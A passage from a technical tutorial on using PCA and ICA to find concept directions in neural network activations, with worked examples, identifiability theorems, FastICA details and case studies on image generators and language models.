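Nothing in this procedure refers to concepts, so it finds them only if they happen to lie along the directions of largest variance. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, give conditions that guarantee this. Suppose that x = As, with as many concepts as dimensions. The components are then the concept directions, up to order and sign, if

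- the coefficients of different concepts are uncorrelated,
- the concept directions are perpendicular, and
- the coefficients' variances are all different, and none is zero.

If the coefficients are uncorrelated, Cov(s) is a diagonal matrix with the variances λ₁, …, λ_d on its diagonal, and C = A·Cov(s)·Aᵀ. If the columns of A are also perpendicular unit vectors, then Aᵀaᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so Caᵢ = λᵢaᵢ. Each concept direction aᵢ is therefore an eigenvector of C, and its eigenvalue is the variance of that concept's coefficient. If the eigenvalues all differ, the only eigenvectors of C are multiples of these directions.

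The last step fails if the variances are equal. If two perpendicular concepts both have variance λ, then C(pa₁ + qa₂) = λ(pa₁ + qa₂) for any p and q, so every direction in their plane is an eigenvector. Which of them PCA returns then depends on noise. If the variances are close but not equal, sampling error still rotates the components away from the concepts. For two independent concepts with variances λ₁ and λ₂, the typical error is about √(λ₁λ₂/N)/(λ₁ − λ₂) radians. With variances of 1.05 and 1, that is about 12° for 10,000 independent rows and 1.2° for a million. Running PCA separately on two halves of the data shows which components are unstable.

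Correlated concepts are common. Leemann and colleagues describe an image classifier that misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. Suppose "dark" and "jack-o'-lantern" had perpendicular directions, variances of 4 and 1, and a correlation of 0.5. Each principal component would then be 17° away from the direction of one of the concepts. If the variances were equal, even a tiny positive correlation would turn the components by 45°, so the first would point along the sum of the two concepts' directions and the second along their difference.

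PCA needs the perpendicularity condition because its components are always perpendicular. Leemann and colleagues consider this condition "rather unlikely in practice". In their tests on pictures with correlated concepts, PCA did worse than the models' original coordinates in all twelve comparisons.

PCA's output does not show when a condition fails. PCA gives perpendicular components with uncorrelated coefficients for any data, so finding these properties in the output is not evidence that the concepts have them.

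### Two concepts that PCA gets wrong

A two-dimensional example shows how PCA can fail without superposition. Let the first concept have direction (1, 0) and variance 4, and let the second have direction (0.6, 0.8) and variance 1. Their coefficients are uncorrelated. Each concept adds its variance times aaᵀ to the covariance matrix, which is therefore

C = 4·[1, 0; 0, 0] + 1·[0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64] = [4.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64],

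with semicolons separating the rows. Its eigenvalues are about 4.42 and 0.58. The first component is (0.99, 0.13), about 7° from the first concept. The second has to be perpendicular to that, so it is (−0.13, 0.99), about 44° from the second concept.

Changing the variances doesn't fix this:

| Variances of the two concepts | First component to first concept | Second component to second concept |
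|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 27° | 63° |
| 4 and 1 | 7° | 44° |
| 100 and 1 | 0.3° | 37° |

As the first concept's variance grows, the first component approaches that concept's direction. The second component approaches (0, 1), which is still 37° from the second concept's direction.

This matters more when the component is used to change an activation than when it is used to detect a concept. With variances of 4 and 1, the coefficient on the second component is 0.72s₂ − 0.13s₁, leaving out the constant from centring. Its correlation with s₂ is 0.94, so it detects the second concept quite well. But adding the component to an activation raises the second concept's strength by 1.24 and lowers the first's by 0.87, which makes it a poor way to change the second concept alone. A researcher who tested the component only as a detector could easily conclude that PCA had found the concept.

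More data can't help, because other concepts could give the same covariance matrix. For example, two perpendicular concepts with variances of 4.42 and 0.58 would give the same matrix, and PCA would correctly identify them. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates the problem with three sets of points that share the same principal components. One is a Gaussian cloud, another is a mixture of several Gaussians, and the third traces the outline of a dinosaur. Telling such cases apart requires information about the data beyond its covariance.

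### How many components to keep

Researchers usually keep only the first k components. The common 90% rule adds up the components' shares of the variance,

fₖ = λₖ/(λ₁ + … + λ_d),

until the total reaches the threshold. Apart from its sensitivity to massive activations, the rule has the drawback that the threshold is arbitrary. In the two-concept example, the first component has 88% of the variance, so a threshold of 85% keeps one component and a threshold of 90% keeps both.

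Keeping only one component replaces each activation with a single number, 0.99s₁ + 0.70s₂, so a high value could come from either concept.

Another approach, called parallel analysis, is to compare the components with those of shuffled data. One shuffles the entries of each column of X separately, so that every coordinate keeps its values but loses its relation to the others, and then runs PCA on the result. After many repetitions, one keeps a component if its variance is larger than almost all the variances of the same-ranked components in the shuffled data. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a 2026 neuroscience paper, applies a similar test with 10,000 permutations to a small table of simulation settings. The p-value is the fraction of permutations that gave a larger variance share than the real data.

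For activations, the result depends heavily on the number of rows, N. If 768 coordinates are unrelated and each has variance 1, sampling noise still produces a largest eigenvalue of about (1 + √(768/N))², which is 3.5 for a thousand rows but only 1.06 for a million. With a million activations, even components that reflect weak correlations between coordinates can pass the test, so it may keep a great many of them. Passing shows that the coordinates are related to each other, but the component may still not be a concept.

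The test can also reject real structure. Shuffling leaves the total variance unchanged, so if the real first component accounts for half of it, the remaining components have on average only half the variance of the shuffled ones. Removing the first component and repeating the test avoids this. The test can't detect a concept that lies along a single coordinate, because shuffling doesn't change that coordinate's variance.

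Course notes from SOCR, a statistics group at the University of Michigan, list two further rules. The broken-stick rule compares the components' shares of the variance with the average lengths of the pieces when a stick is broken at random into d parts. For d = 768, the longest piece averages 0.94% of the stick, so the rule keeps the first component only if it explains more than that share of the variance. Cross-validation tests how well k components reconstruct data that PCA wasn't fitted to. Holding out whole activations isn't enough, since adding a component can never make the reconstruction worse. The test also has to hide some coordinates of each held-out activation and predict them from the others.

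All of these rules rank components by variance, so they can discard a rare concept even if it is very strong when it occurs. A concept that is active with probability p and strength t has a variance of t²p(1 − p). A concept with strength 10 in one token out of 10,000 therefore has a variance of about 0.01, while one with strength 1 in half of all tokens has a variance of 0.25. Discarding components deletes the rare concept completely if its direction is perpendicular to all the components that are kept. Otherwise, part of it survives, mixed into the coefficients of more common concepts. Keeping all the components is safer when rare concepts matter.

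### Waves with no concept behind them

PCA can also return patterns that look meaningful but come from the smoothness of the data. As Dyer and Kording explain, Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that smooth or randomly shifted signals give wave-shaped components even if nothing in the data oscillates.

In a 2012 blog post, Konstantin generated one signal with 50 five-point steps of random height, then made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. PCA on the copies returned sine waves, although the original signal was random.

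The reason lies in the covariance matrix. When all shifts are equally likely, the covariance between positions i and j depends only on the distance between them, so one can write it as c(i − j). Multiplying this matrix by a wave cos(ωj) that fits a whole number of times into the signal gives

Σⱼ c(i − j)·cos(ωj) = cos(ωi)·Σₖ c(k)·cos(ωk).

The result is the same wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. If nearby positions have similar values, the constant is largest for slow waves, so these come first. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for physical systems in which every position is equivalent. PCA on photographs also produces wave-shaped components, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

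PCA can produce extra components when neurons follow the same signal at slightly different times. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) considers neurons that all follow a bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own small time shift τ. Since z(t + τ) is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), the data also vary along the slope z′(t), and PCA can return that slope as a separate component. In recordings from a memory task, the second and third components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one and were probably artifacts, according to the paper.

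With neural networks, this is a risk whenever the rows have a natural order, such as layers, training steps or positions in a text. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* discusses how an activation changes from layer to layer. Each layer adds an update to the previous activation, so if the updates were unrelated, the activation would follow a random walk. For a long random walk in very many dimensions, the k-th component's share of the variance approaches 6/(π²k²), which gives 61% for the first and 15% for the second. The coefficients on these two components trace a smooth parabola when plotted against each other, which a researcher could easily mistake for an organized, two-dimensional computation.

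Economists have the same problem with data that drift over time. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, proved that a few components can account for nearly all the variation in such data even if the series have no common factors. Both a plot of the eigenvalues and the standard statistical criteria for choosing the number of factors then falsely indicate that there are a few.

Shuffling each column doesn't rule out phantom components, because it also destroys the smoothness that produces them, so they pass the test. A better comparison is artificial data that are equally smooth but contain no concept, such as random walks with the same number and size of steps. If PCA on these data gives components with similar shapes and variance shares, smoothness is enough to explain the original components.

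A wave can also come from something the network does represent. Bushnaq and colleagues may have found an example in GPT-2 Small, where the activations along two directions rose and fell like sine waves with the token's position. The network clearly represents position, but any smooth code that gives nearby positions similar activations could produce several waves, so the waves shouldn't count as separate concepts.

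### Controls for image generators

Some of the best-known early results with PCA came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) wanted to control properties such as age or lighting without labeling any pictures. One of the generators they used, StyleGAN, first converts its random input into a vector w of 512 numbers, which controls every later layer. They sampled many random inputs, ran PCA on the resulting vectors w, and added multiples of a component to w to see how the picture changed.

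BigGAN, another generator, has no such vector w, so they ran PCA on the activations of its first linear layer instead. They then used linear regression to find the direction in the random input that best matched each component, which let them edit pictures by changing the input.

Across the models, large changes of layout and viewpoint appeared only in about the first 20 components. In StyleGAN2, the first 100 were enough to describe a picture's overall appearance, while the other 412 made subtle but visible changes. With a model trained on cats, fixing the first eight coefficients and randomizing the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat and background changed. Randomizing the first eight and fixing the rest changed the pose but kept the appearance. Using eight random directions instead of the first eight components did not separate pose from appearance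 in this way.

Individual components sometimes mixed concepts. For faces, the first component was a fairly pure control for apparent gender, but the second changed both gender and head rotation. Härkönen and colleagues got a purer rotation by applying the second component only to the generator's first three layers. This was possible because StyleGAN can receive a different w at each layer, which most networks don't allow.

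Other mixtures remained after this step. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that such pairs reflect correlations in the training pictures. Their evidence is mostly visual, and people chose the successful edits by browsing components and layers. This evidence shows that PCA gives useful directions to explore, but not how often a component matches one concept.

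*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) replaces GANSpace with SliderSpace, which finds named controls for newer image generators, because GANSpace's directions are only sometimes recognizable and many still mix several concepts.

### One component for clean and noisy signals

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) compares PCA directly with an SAE on PolarBERT, a network that estimates which direction a neutrino came from. PolarBERT takes in the light pulses that the IceCube detector records in the Antarctic ice, and it summarizes each event in an activation of 256 numbers. Some pulses are "auxiliary", which means the detector didn't fully digitize them, and these are more likely to be noise. The researchers call an event clean if under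 5% of its pulses are auxiliary and these carry under 5% of its light.

They trained an SAE with 1,024 directions and found one that was active for bright, clean events and another for events dominated by auxiliary pulses. PCA combined the two properties in its tenth component. The table gives the probability that each method scores a random event from the target group above one from the contrasting group, so 0.5 is chance.

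| Target group | Tenth component | SAE direction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean events | 0.846 | 0.911 |
| Auxiliary-dominated events | 0.847 | 0.840 |
| Events with high total charge (much light) | 0.848 | 0.532 |

The SAE was better than PCA at recognizing clean events, even in the strictest comparison of otherwise similar events (0.787 to 0.727). The two methods differed little on auxiliary-dominated events. PCA was far better on bright events, but the researchers had already rejected the SAE direction used in that comparison as a measure of brightness.

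PCA's result may not be a mistake. Clean and auxiliary-dominated events are opposite ends of one scale, so a single component can represent both, with positive coefficients for one end and negative coefficients for the other. The SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two directions even if the network uses only one. The brightness result fits the theorem's condition on correlations, since auxiliary-dominated events were also dimmer in this sample. The SAE didn't fully separate brightness from cleanness either, since its direction for clean events also distinguished bright clean events from dim ones.

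The SAE's directions also varied between training runs. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four SAEs with different random seeds. A direction for clean events passed all their checks in three of the SAEs, but a direction for auxiliary-dominated events passed in only one. PCA has no random starting point, so it finds the same directions each time it is run on the same data, provided the eigenvalues are distinct.

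The neutrino model also shows what discarding low-variance components could lose. Keeping only the top nine components would have removed the one that tracked event quality. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues separately looked for the directions that most affect the model's estimate of the neutrino's origin, and found that one axis accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity across events. Its cosines with the first two components were 0.62 and 0.52, so together they capture only about 65% of its squared length.

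## Finding independent directions with ICA

Different sets of concepts can produce the same covariance matrix, so PCA can't distinguish them. ICA often can, because it also uses information that the covariance leaves out. It assumes that the concepts' coefficients are statistically independent and searches for directions whose coefficients are as close to independent as possible. A classic use is separating two voices when two microphones each record a mixture of both.

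### Why independence says more than lack of correlation

Two coefficients are uncorrelated if the average of their product equals the product of their averages. They are independent if the value of one gives no information about the other, which means that p(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁)p(s₂).

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, illustrate the difference between uncorrelated and independent coefficients with a pair (s₁, s₂) that is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). s₁, s₂ and their product all average zero, so s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated. But they aren't independent, because s₂ must be 0 whenever s₁ is 1. If they were independent, the average of s₁²s₂² would be the average of s₁² times the average of s₂², or ½ × ½ = ¼. Instead it is 0, because either s₁ or s₂ is always zero.

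PCA only makes its coefficients uncorrelated. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, attributes PCA's perpendicular directions to this limit. Every rotation of whitened data also has uncorrelated coordinates, so choosing between rotations requires a criterion other than correlation.

### Why mixtures look more Gaussian than their parts

ICA usually searches for directions along which the data is non-Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the quantities themselves. The data should therefore look more Gaussian along a direction that mixes several concepts than along one that represents only one.

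Excess kurtosis makes this precise. For a coefficient y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3,

where E stands for the average over inputs. It is zero for a Gaussian. If s₁ and s₂ are independent with variance 1, and y = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ with w₁² + w₂² = 1, then

kurt(y) = w₁⁴·kurt(s₁) + w₂⁴·kurt(s₂).

Suppose both concepts have the same kurtosis. A direction that reads only one of them has that kurtosis too, while an equal mixture has w₁⁴ = w₂⁴ = ¼, so its kurtosis is half that value. For an equal mixture of ten such concepts, it is a tenth. The directions with the most extreme kurtosis are therefore those that read a single concept.

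Rare concepts have high excess kurtosis. If a coefficient is zero except in a fraction p of inputs, where it is equally likely to be +t or −t, its excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3. For a concept present in one input out of 100, this is 97, however small t is. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it may put the same concept near the bottom.

### Centring, whitening and rotating

ICA has three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation.
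2. Whiten the result by dividing each activation's coefficient on every principal component by that component's standard deviation. In symbols, z = Λ^(−1/2)Vᵀ(x − x̄), where V holds the components as columns and Λ holds their variances on its diagonal.
3. Rotate the whitened data until the coordinates are as non-Gaussian as possible.

A rotation is enough because whitening makes the concept directions perpendicular, even if they weren't before. Suppose the whitened data is z = Ãs, with every coefficient in s centred and scaled to variance 1. If the coefficients are uncorrelated, their covariance is the identity, so the covariance of z is ÃÃᵀ. Whitening makes that covariance the identity too, so the columns of Ã must be perpendicular and of length one. For d = 768, this reduces the number of values to estimate from 589,824 to 294,528.

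Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate the three steps with two independent, uniformly distributed coefficients, which fill a square when plotted against each other. Mixing them turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges lie along the concept directions. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but a rotated one, and ICA has to find the rotation.

FastICA, the most widely used algorithm for the third step, looks for a unit vector w that maximizes

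J(w) = (E[G(w·z)] − E[G(ν)])²,

where ν is a standard Gaussian variable and G is usually log cosh. Choosing G(u) = u⁴ would give the square of the kurtosis, but a few outliers can dominate a fourth power. A coefficient of 10 contributes 10,000 to the average of u⁴ and only about 9.3 to the average of log cosh u.

The derivative of log cosh u is tanh u, and the update is

w⁺ = E[z·tanh(w·z)] − E[1 − tanh²(w·z)]·w,

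followed by dividing w⁺ by its length. FastICA starts from a random w and repeats this until w stops changing, apart from its sign. The update approximates Newton's method, so there is no step size to tune.

One way to find many components is to run the updates for one component at a time, subtracting from each new w its projections onto the earlier ones. Another is to update all the components together, as the rows of a matrix W, and replace W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W after each round. This keeps the rows perpendicular without favouring the components found first.

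### The two concepts again

The earlier two-concept example shows what the rotation adds. The first concept had direction (1, 0) and variance 4, and the second had direction (0.6, 0.8) and variance 1. PCA's second component was 44° from the second concept. ICA's result also depends on how the coefficients are distributed, so suppose they are independent and each is zero in 90% of inputs and otherwise has a fixed size and a random sign. Both coefficients then have an excess kurtosis of 7.

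After whitening, the concept directions are (0.94, −0.33) and (0.33, 0.94). They are now perpendicular, but 19.3° away from the whitened principal components, which are the coordinate axes. The kurtosis shows which rotation is right:

| Direction in the whitened data | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Either concept | 7.0 |
| Either principal component | 5.6 |
| Halfway between the concepts | 3.5 |

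With G(u) = u⁴/4 in place of log cosh, the FastICA update is simple enough to follow by hand. Let w₁ and w₂ be the parts of w along the two concepts. The update multiplies out to

w⁺ = (7w₁³, 7w₂³),

so each round cubes the ratio of w₂ to w₁. Starting from the first principal component, the ratio goes from 0.35 to 0.043 to 0.00008, and the angle to the first concept falls from 19.3° to 2.5° to 0.005°.

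Undoing the whitening gives the writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are the directions of the two concepts. The reading directions are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), so neither concept distorts the reading of the other.

Liu and Han write the log-cosh objective as a plain maximization of the average of log cosh, which would fail in this example. The average is lower for a sparse coefficient than for a Gaussian. It is 0.25 along either concept, 0.30 halfway between them and 0.37 for a Gaussian, so a program that simply maximized it would return the worst mixture. *A convergence and asymptotic analysis of the generalized symmetric FastICA algorithm* (2014) gives the general test. With g = tanh and g′ its derivative, a concept is a local minimum if E[g′(s) − g(s)s] is positive and a local maximum if it is negative. Here the value is about +0.59, so both concepts are minima. The FastICA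 update converges to either kind of point, so it works with either sign, but anyone who replaces it with ordinary gradient ascent should use the squared difference J(w).

### When ICA is guaranteed to find the concepts

Comon proved the main result about when this works. Suppose that x = As, and that

- the coefficients are independent, with nonzero variances,
- at most one of them is Gaussian, and
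- A is square and invertible.

Any linear transformation of x that gives independent coefficients then recovers the original ones, up to order and scale. This guarantee, unlike PCA's, doesn't require perpendicular directions or unequal variances.

According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, Comon's proof relied on the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are themselves independent, every variable with a nonzero weight in both must be Gaussian. A non-Gaussian concept can therefore contribute to only one of the recovered coefficients. If only one concept is Gaussian, it too can contribute to only one coefficient, because contributing to two would make them correlated.

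Two Gaussian concepts break the argument. After whitening, their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π)·exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating this round cloud of points changes nothing. If both concepts in the example were Gaussian, the excess kurtosis would be zero in every direction, and no amount of data would reveal the 19.3° rotation.

If several of a layer's concepts are Gaussian, ICA can still recover the others, but the directions it returns within the Gaussian part are arbitrary. This may explain some results from Liu and Han, who asked people to label 150 randomly chosen components from three language models. Only one of the ten components with an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140.

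### Correlated concepts

Independence is plausible when the sources are physically separate. Hyvärinen and Oja describe recordings of the brain's magnetic field made with a helmet of 122 sensors. ICA isolated the signals from eye blinks, the heartbeat, the muscles used in biting, and a digital watch one meter from the helmet. Concepts in text and pictures are rarely so separate. For example, Paris appears more often in French text than in English text, so the concepts "French" and "Paris" are not independent.

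Leemann and colleagues measured how much such correlations matter. They used Shapes3D, a set of artificial pictures with six known properties, such as floor colour and object size. They trained an image classifier with a six-dimensional activation and tried to recover the six properties from that activation. In some versions of the data, they correlated the floor and background colours by choosing pictures in which the two values, each between 0 and 1, differed by a random amount with standard deviation s, so a smaller s means a stronger correlation. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each component predicts exactly one property and each property is predicted by exactly one component.

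| Method | Uncorrelated | s = 0.2 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |

ICA scored far higher than any other method tested when the properties were uncorrelated. Correlating one pair of properties cut its score by more than half and put it below PCA. Its score rose again at s = 0.1. Leemann and colleagues suggest this is because two properties that nearly always agree behave like one, so the properties are again close to independent.

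They also tested four kinds of autoencoder, networks trained to compress pictures and rebuild them, each with three choices of correlated pair. In these twelve comparisons, ICA beat PCA nine times but beat the network's original coordinates only twice. Correlation may not be the only reason for ICA's weak results, since these autoencoders are trained to keep their activations roughly Gaussian, which also makes it harder for ICA to find independent directions.

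The last two rows of the table are Leemann and colleagues' alternatives to ICA. Instead of assuming anything about how often concepts occur together, they use the effect of each concept on the picture:

- **Disjoint mechanisms** assumes that small changes in different concepts alter different pixels, as changing a bird's wings and changing its legs would. The method computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, then looks for directions whose gradients don't overlap.
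- **Independent mechanisms** lets the affected pixels overlap but requires the concepts' effects on the picture to be perpendicular. The relative sizes of these effects must also differ between at least two pictures. Otherwise the method can't decide, for example, whether to split a sky into left and right or into upper and lower.

Both methods provably recover the concepts if their assumptions hold, even when the concepts are correlated or Gaussian. On the autoencoders, the disjoint method had the best score in eleven of the twelve comparisons, beating the original coordinates by up to 29%. But it was much worse than ICA on the classifier without correlations, so it isn't a general replacement. Both methods need gradients for many inputs. Leemann and colleagues recommend the disjoint method particularly for images.

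### Sparsity or independence

Researchers have long disagreed about why ICA works when it does. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (2009), Ingrid Daubechies and colleagues studied FastICA and Infomax, two popular ICA algorithms used to analyse brain scans. They argued from artificial examples that the algorithms succeed because they handle sparse components well, not because the components are independent. Vince Calhoun and colleagues replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (2013) that the experiments didn't prove this, and that the algorithms do what their designers intended.

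A small extension of Hyvärinen and Oja's four-point example shows how both descriptions can fit. Two concepts each have a coefficient that is +1 or −1 in a fraction p of inputs and 0 otherwise, and they are never active at once. The concepts are sparse but dependent. The excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3 along each concept's direction and 1/(2p) − 3 along the direction halfway between them.

In the original example, p = ½ and these values are −1 and −2. The halfway directions are further from Gaussian, so ICA returns them instead of the concept directions. Their coefficients are never zero, so they are less sparse than those of the concepts, but they are exactly independent because all four combinations of signs are equally likely.

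With p = 0.01, the values are 97 and 47, so ICA returns the concepts themselves even though they are dependent. The dependence is very weak, because these concepts never occur together and two independent concepts this rare would do so in only one input in 10,000.

For rare concepts, the sparse directions and the nearly independent ones can be the same, so the dispute has little practical importance. It matters more for common concepts, where the two can differ. So sparse, readable components from ICA aren't evidence that the underlying concepts are independent.

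### Image patches and word vectors

Researchers applied ICA to images and words long before they applied it to large language models. In a well-known early result, ICA on small patches of photographs returned short edges at different positions and angles. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) reproduced this with 100,000 patches from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The components resembled the filters that AlexNet, an image classifier, had learned in its first layer. PCA on the same patches gave waves spanning the whole patch. When Ricci and colleagues trained three classifiers, the excess kurtosis of the first layer's outputs rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. In AlexNet, the edge filters began to form during this rise.

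In *Discovering universal geometry in embeddings with ICA* (2023), Hiroaki Yamagiwa, Momose Oyama and Hidetoshi Shimodaira ran ICA on word vectors from several languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. They used translations to match components between languages and found that many matched components had similar meanings. They also found related components in different kinds of language model and in image models. Since they ran ICA separately on each set of vectors, the agreement suggests that these components reflect regularities in language and in what it describes, rather than accidents of one training run. It doesn't show that each component is a single concept, because concepts that are correlated in every language could produce the same mixture in each.

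### Fitting ICA to a language model

ICA was slower to catch on for the activations of large language models, partly because FastICA often fails to converge on them. Liu and Han note that an earlier comparison with SAEs used a standard, unoptimized implementation. Their own procedure for a layer is as follows:

1. Scale every activation to length one, then centre and whiten.
2. Run FastICA on all d components together, and record how much each component's direction changes from one iteration to the next.
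3. Accept the layer if every component changes by less than 0.0001 within the allowed number of iterations.
4. If some don't, accept the layer anyway if the 95th percentile of the changes is below the limit. Keep the remaining components, but mark them as unstable.
5. If the layer still fails, halve the number of components and start again, stopping at 16.

The fourth step prevents a few slow or oscillating components from causing the whole layer to be rejected. In GPT-2 Small, this rule allows up to 38 of the 768 components to be unstable.

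Liu and Han tested the first and fourth steps on GPT-2 Small with a million activations. The table shows how many of its 12 layers passed without reducing the number of components:

| Activations | Every component must converge | 95th-percentile rule as fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Original lengths | 2 | 6 |
| Scaled to length one | 8 | 10 |

Together, the two steps raised the count from 2 to 10 and cut total iterations by 21.5%. Scaling made the larger difference. The fallback relaxes the definition of success, so the increase from 8 to 10 doesn't mean that FastICA fitted those two layers better.

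Convergence shows only that the directions have stopped moving, not that they are reliable. With scaled activations, 9 layers met the strict convergence rule with 1,000 activations, and 8 met it with a million. But 1,000 activations are far too few to estimate 768 directions reliably.

### Kurtosis and context length

After fitting the ICA components, Liu and Han compared their excess kurtosis with that of random directions and of directions from public SAEs, in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE directions were clearly less so, and ICA components were the least Gaussian.

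ICA unsurprisingly scores highest, since it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison may also favour ICA because Liu and Han projected activations onto ICA's reading directions but onto the SAEs' writing directions. Writing directions pick up more interference and so should look more Gaussian. The SAE result is more informative, because training an SAE doesn't directly reward high kurtosis. It suggests that two quite different methods find directions with similar statistics.

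Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each component needs. For every component, they took the tokens on which it was strongest, usually about 20. They reran the model on shortened text that began at the chosen token or a few tokens before it, and found the shortest piece, up to 11 tokens, for which the component kept its sign and stayed among the 15 strongest. They call the average of these lengths the effective receptive field.

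In early layers, most components depended only on the token itself or a few tokens. Later layers had more components that depended on longer context, but the components that depended on the longest context were often most common in the middle layers. A component in the first layer of GPT-2 Small for the word "after" had a receptive field of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 298. A component in a later layer for repeated section headers had a receptive field of 7.7 and an excess kurtosis of 23.

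In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to have smaller receptive fields, with rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50. Components with very high kurtosis therefore tend to detect particular words or short phrases. These are easy to label, but someone who looks only at the highest-kurtosis components may miss the ones that track a topic or a repeated structure.

The measure has a weakness, because cutting the text also moves the token close to the beginning. For example, one component in GPT-2 Small tracks early positions in a document and has a receptive field of 1. It would be active in any very short text, whatever the words.

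### How much data ICA needs

FastICA starts from a random direction, and in high dimensions the activations projected onto almost any random direction are nearly Gaussian. If there are too few activations, sampling noise hides the slight departures from a Gaussian that should guide the first steps.

Ricci and colleagues studied how many samples FastICA needs, using artificial data that were Gaussian in every direction but one. They proved that the number needed to find that direction from a random start grows roughly as d⁴, although other efficient algorithms need only about d². For d = 768, d² is about 590,000 and d⁴ is about 350 billion. These figures show how the requirement grows and aren't exact thresholds. The coefficient along the hidden direction in their experiments was only mildly non-Gaussian, a value of +1 or −1 with added noise. On ImageNet patches, which are much less Gaussian,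 FastICA found a non-Gaussian direction with a number of samples proportional to d².

A million activations are therefore probably enough for the strongly non-Gaussian components of GPT-2 Small. It is less clear that they are enough for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, which makes d² about 5.3 million.

Too little data can also produce spurious components. A typical whitened activation has length √d, so a direction pointing at one of them has a coefficient of about √d on that activation. This value alone adds about d²/N to the excess kurtosis. For GPT-2 Small, that is 0.6 with a million activations but 59 with 10,000. FastICA with log cosh is less sensitive to single activations, but it still helps to recompute each component's kurtosis on activations that ICA wasn't fitted to, because a real component should keep most of its kurtosis there.

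### Checking stability with repeated runs

If the data fit Comon's assumptions and there are enough of them, FastICA should find the same directions from nearly any starting point. Researchers can test this by running it many times. Icasso, a procedure that Johan Himberg and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2003, organizes the results:

1. Run FastICA many times, with a new random start, a new random resample of the data, or both.
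2. Collect the components from all the runs and compute the absolute correlation between the coefficients of every pair. Taking absolute values matters because each component's sign is arbitrary.
3. Group similar components into clusters, usually as many as there are components in one run.
4. Score each cluster by its average similarity within the cluster minus its average similarity to components outside it.
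5. Keep the most central member of each cluster that scores well.

A stable component gives a tight cluster with about one member from each run and a score close to 1. A loose cluster may come from near-Gaussian concepts, too little data, or a search that stopped at a poor solution. Rerunning ICA from new starting points on the same data tests only the search, so it helps to resample the data as well. For text, resampling whole documents is best, since resampling single tokens would make the components look more stable than they are.

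Unlike Liu and Han's convergence rule, Icasso tests whether ICA finds the same components from different starts. But a stable component can still be a mixture, because ICA can return the same mixture of two concepts in every run if they are correlated throughout the data.

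## What PCA and ICA return when concepts outnumber dimensions

ICA can return a stable mixture of concepts when the concepts are correlated, and also when they are independent but outnumber the dimensions. Comon's guarantee requires a square mixing matrix A, and the guarantee for PCA requires as many concepts as dimensions, so neither holds in superposition. Both methods still return up to d components that look normal. An example with three concepts in a plane shows what these components can be.

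### Three concepts in two dimensions

Place three independent concepts 120° apart, as in Shi and colleagues' example:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If every coefficient has variance 1, the covariance matrix is

C = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ + a₃a₃ᵀ = [1.5, 0; 0, 1.5].

The variance is 1.5 in every direction, so all perpendicular pairs satisfy PCA's criterion equally well. The pair PCA returns depends on sampling noise and changes with a new sample.

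PCA's two components are perpendicular, so they can't both match concepts. A component and its negative are equivalent, so each concept can be treated as a line, and the three lines are at 0°, 60° and 120°. The angles between each component and its nearest line always add up to 30°. If PCA matches one concept exactly, its other component lies midway between the lines of the remaining two.

ICA can use the kurtosis as well as the variance, but here the kurtosis doesn't help. The relevant quantity is the fourth-order cumulant, which for a single coefficient is its excess kurtosis times its squared variance. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, give a formula for the cumulants of x = As that holds for any number of independent concepts. Along a direction u of length one, it becomes

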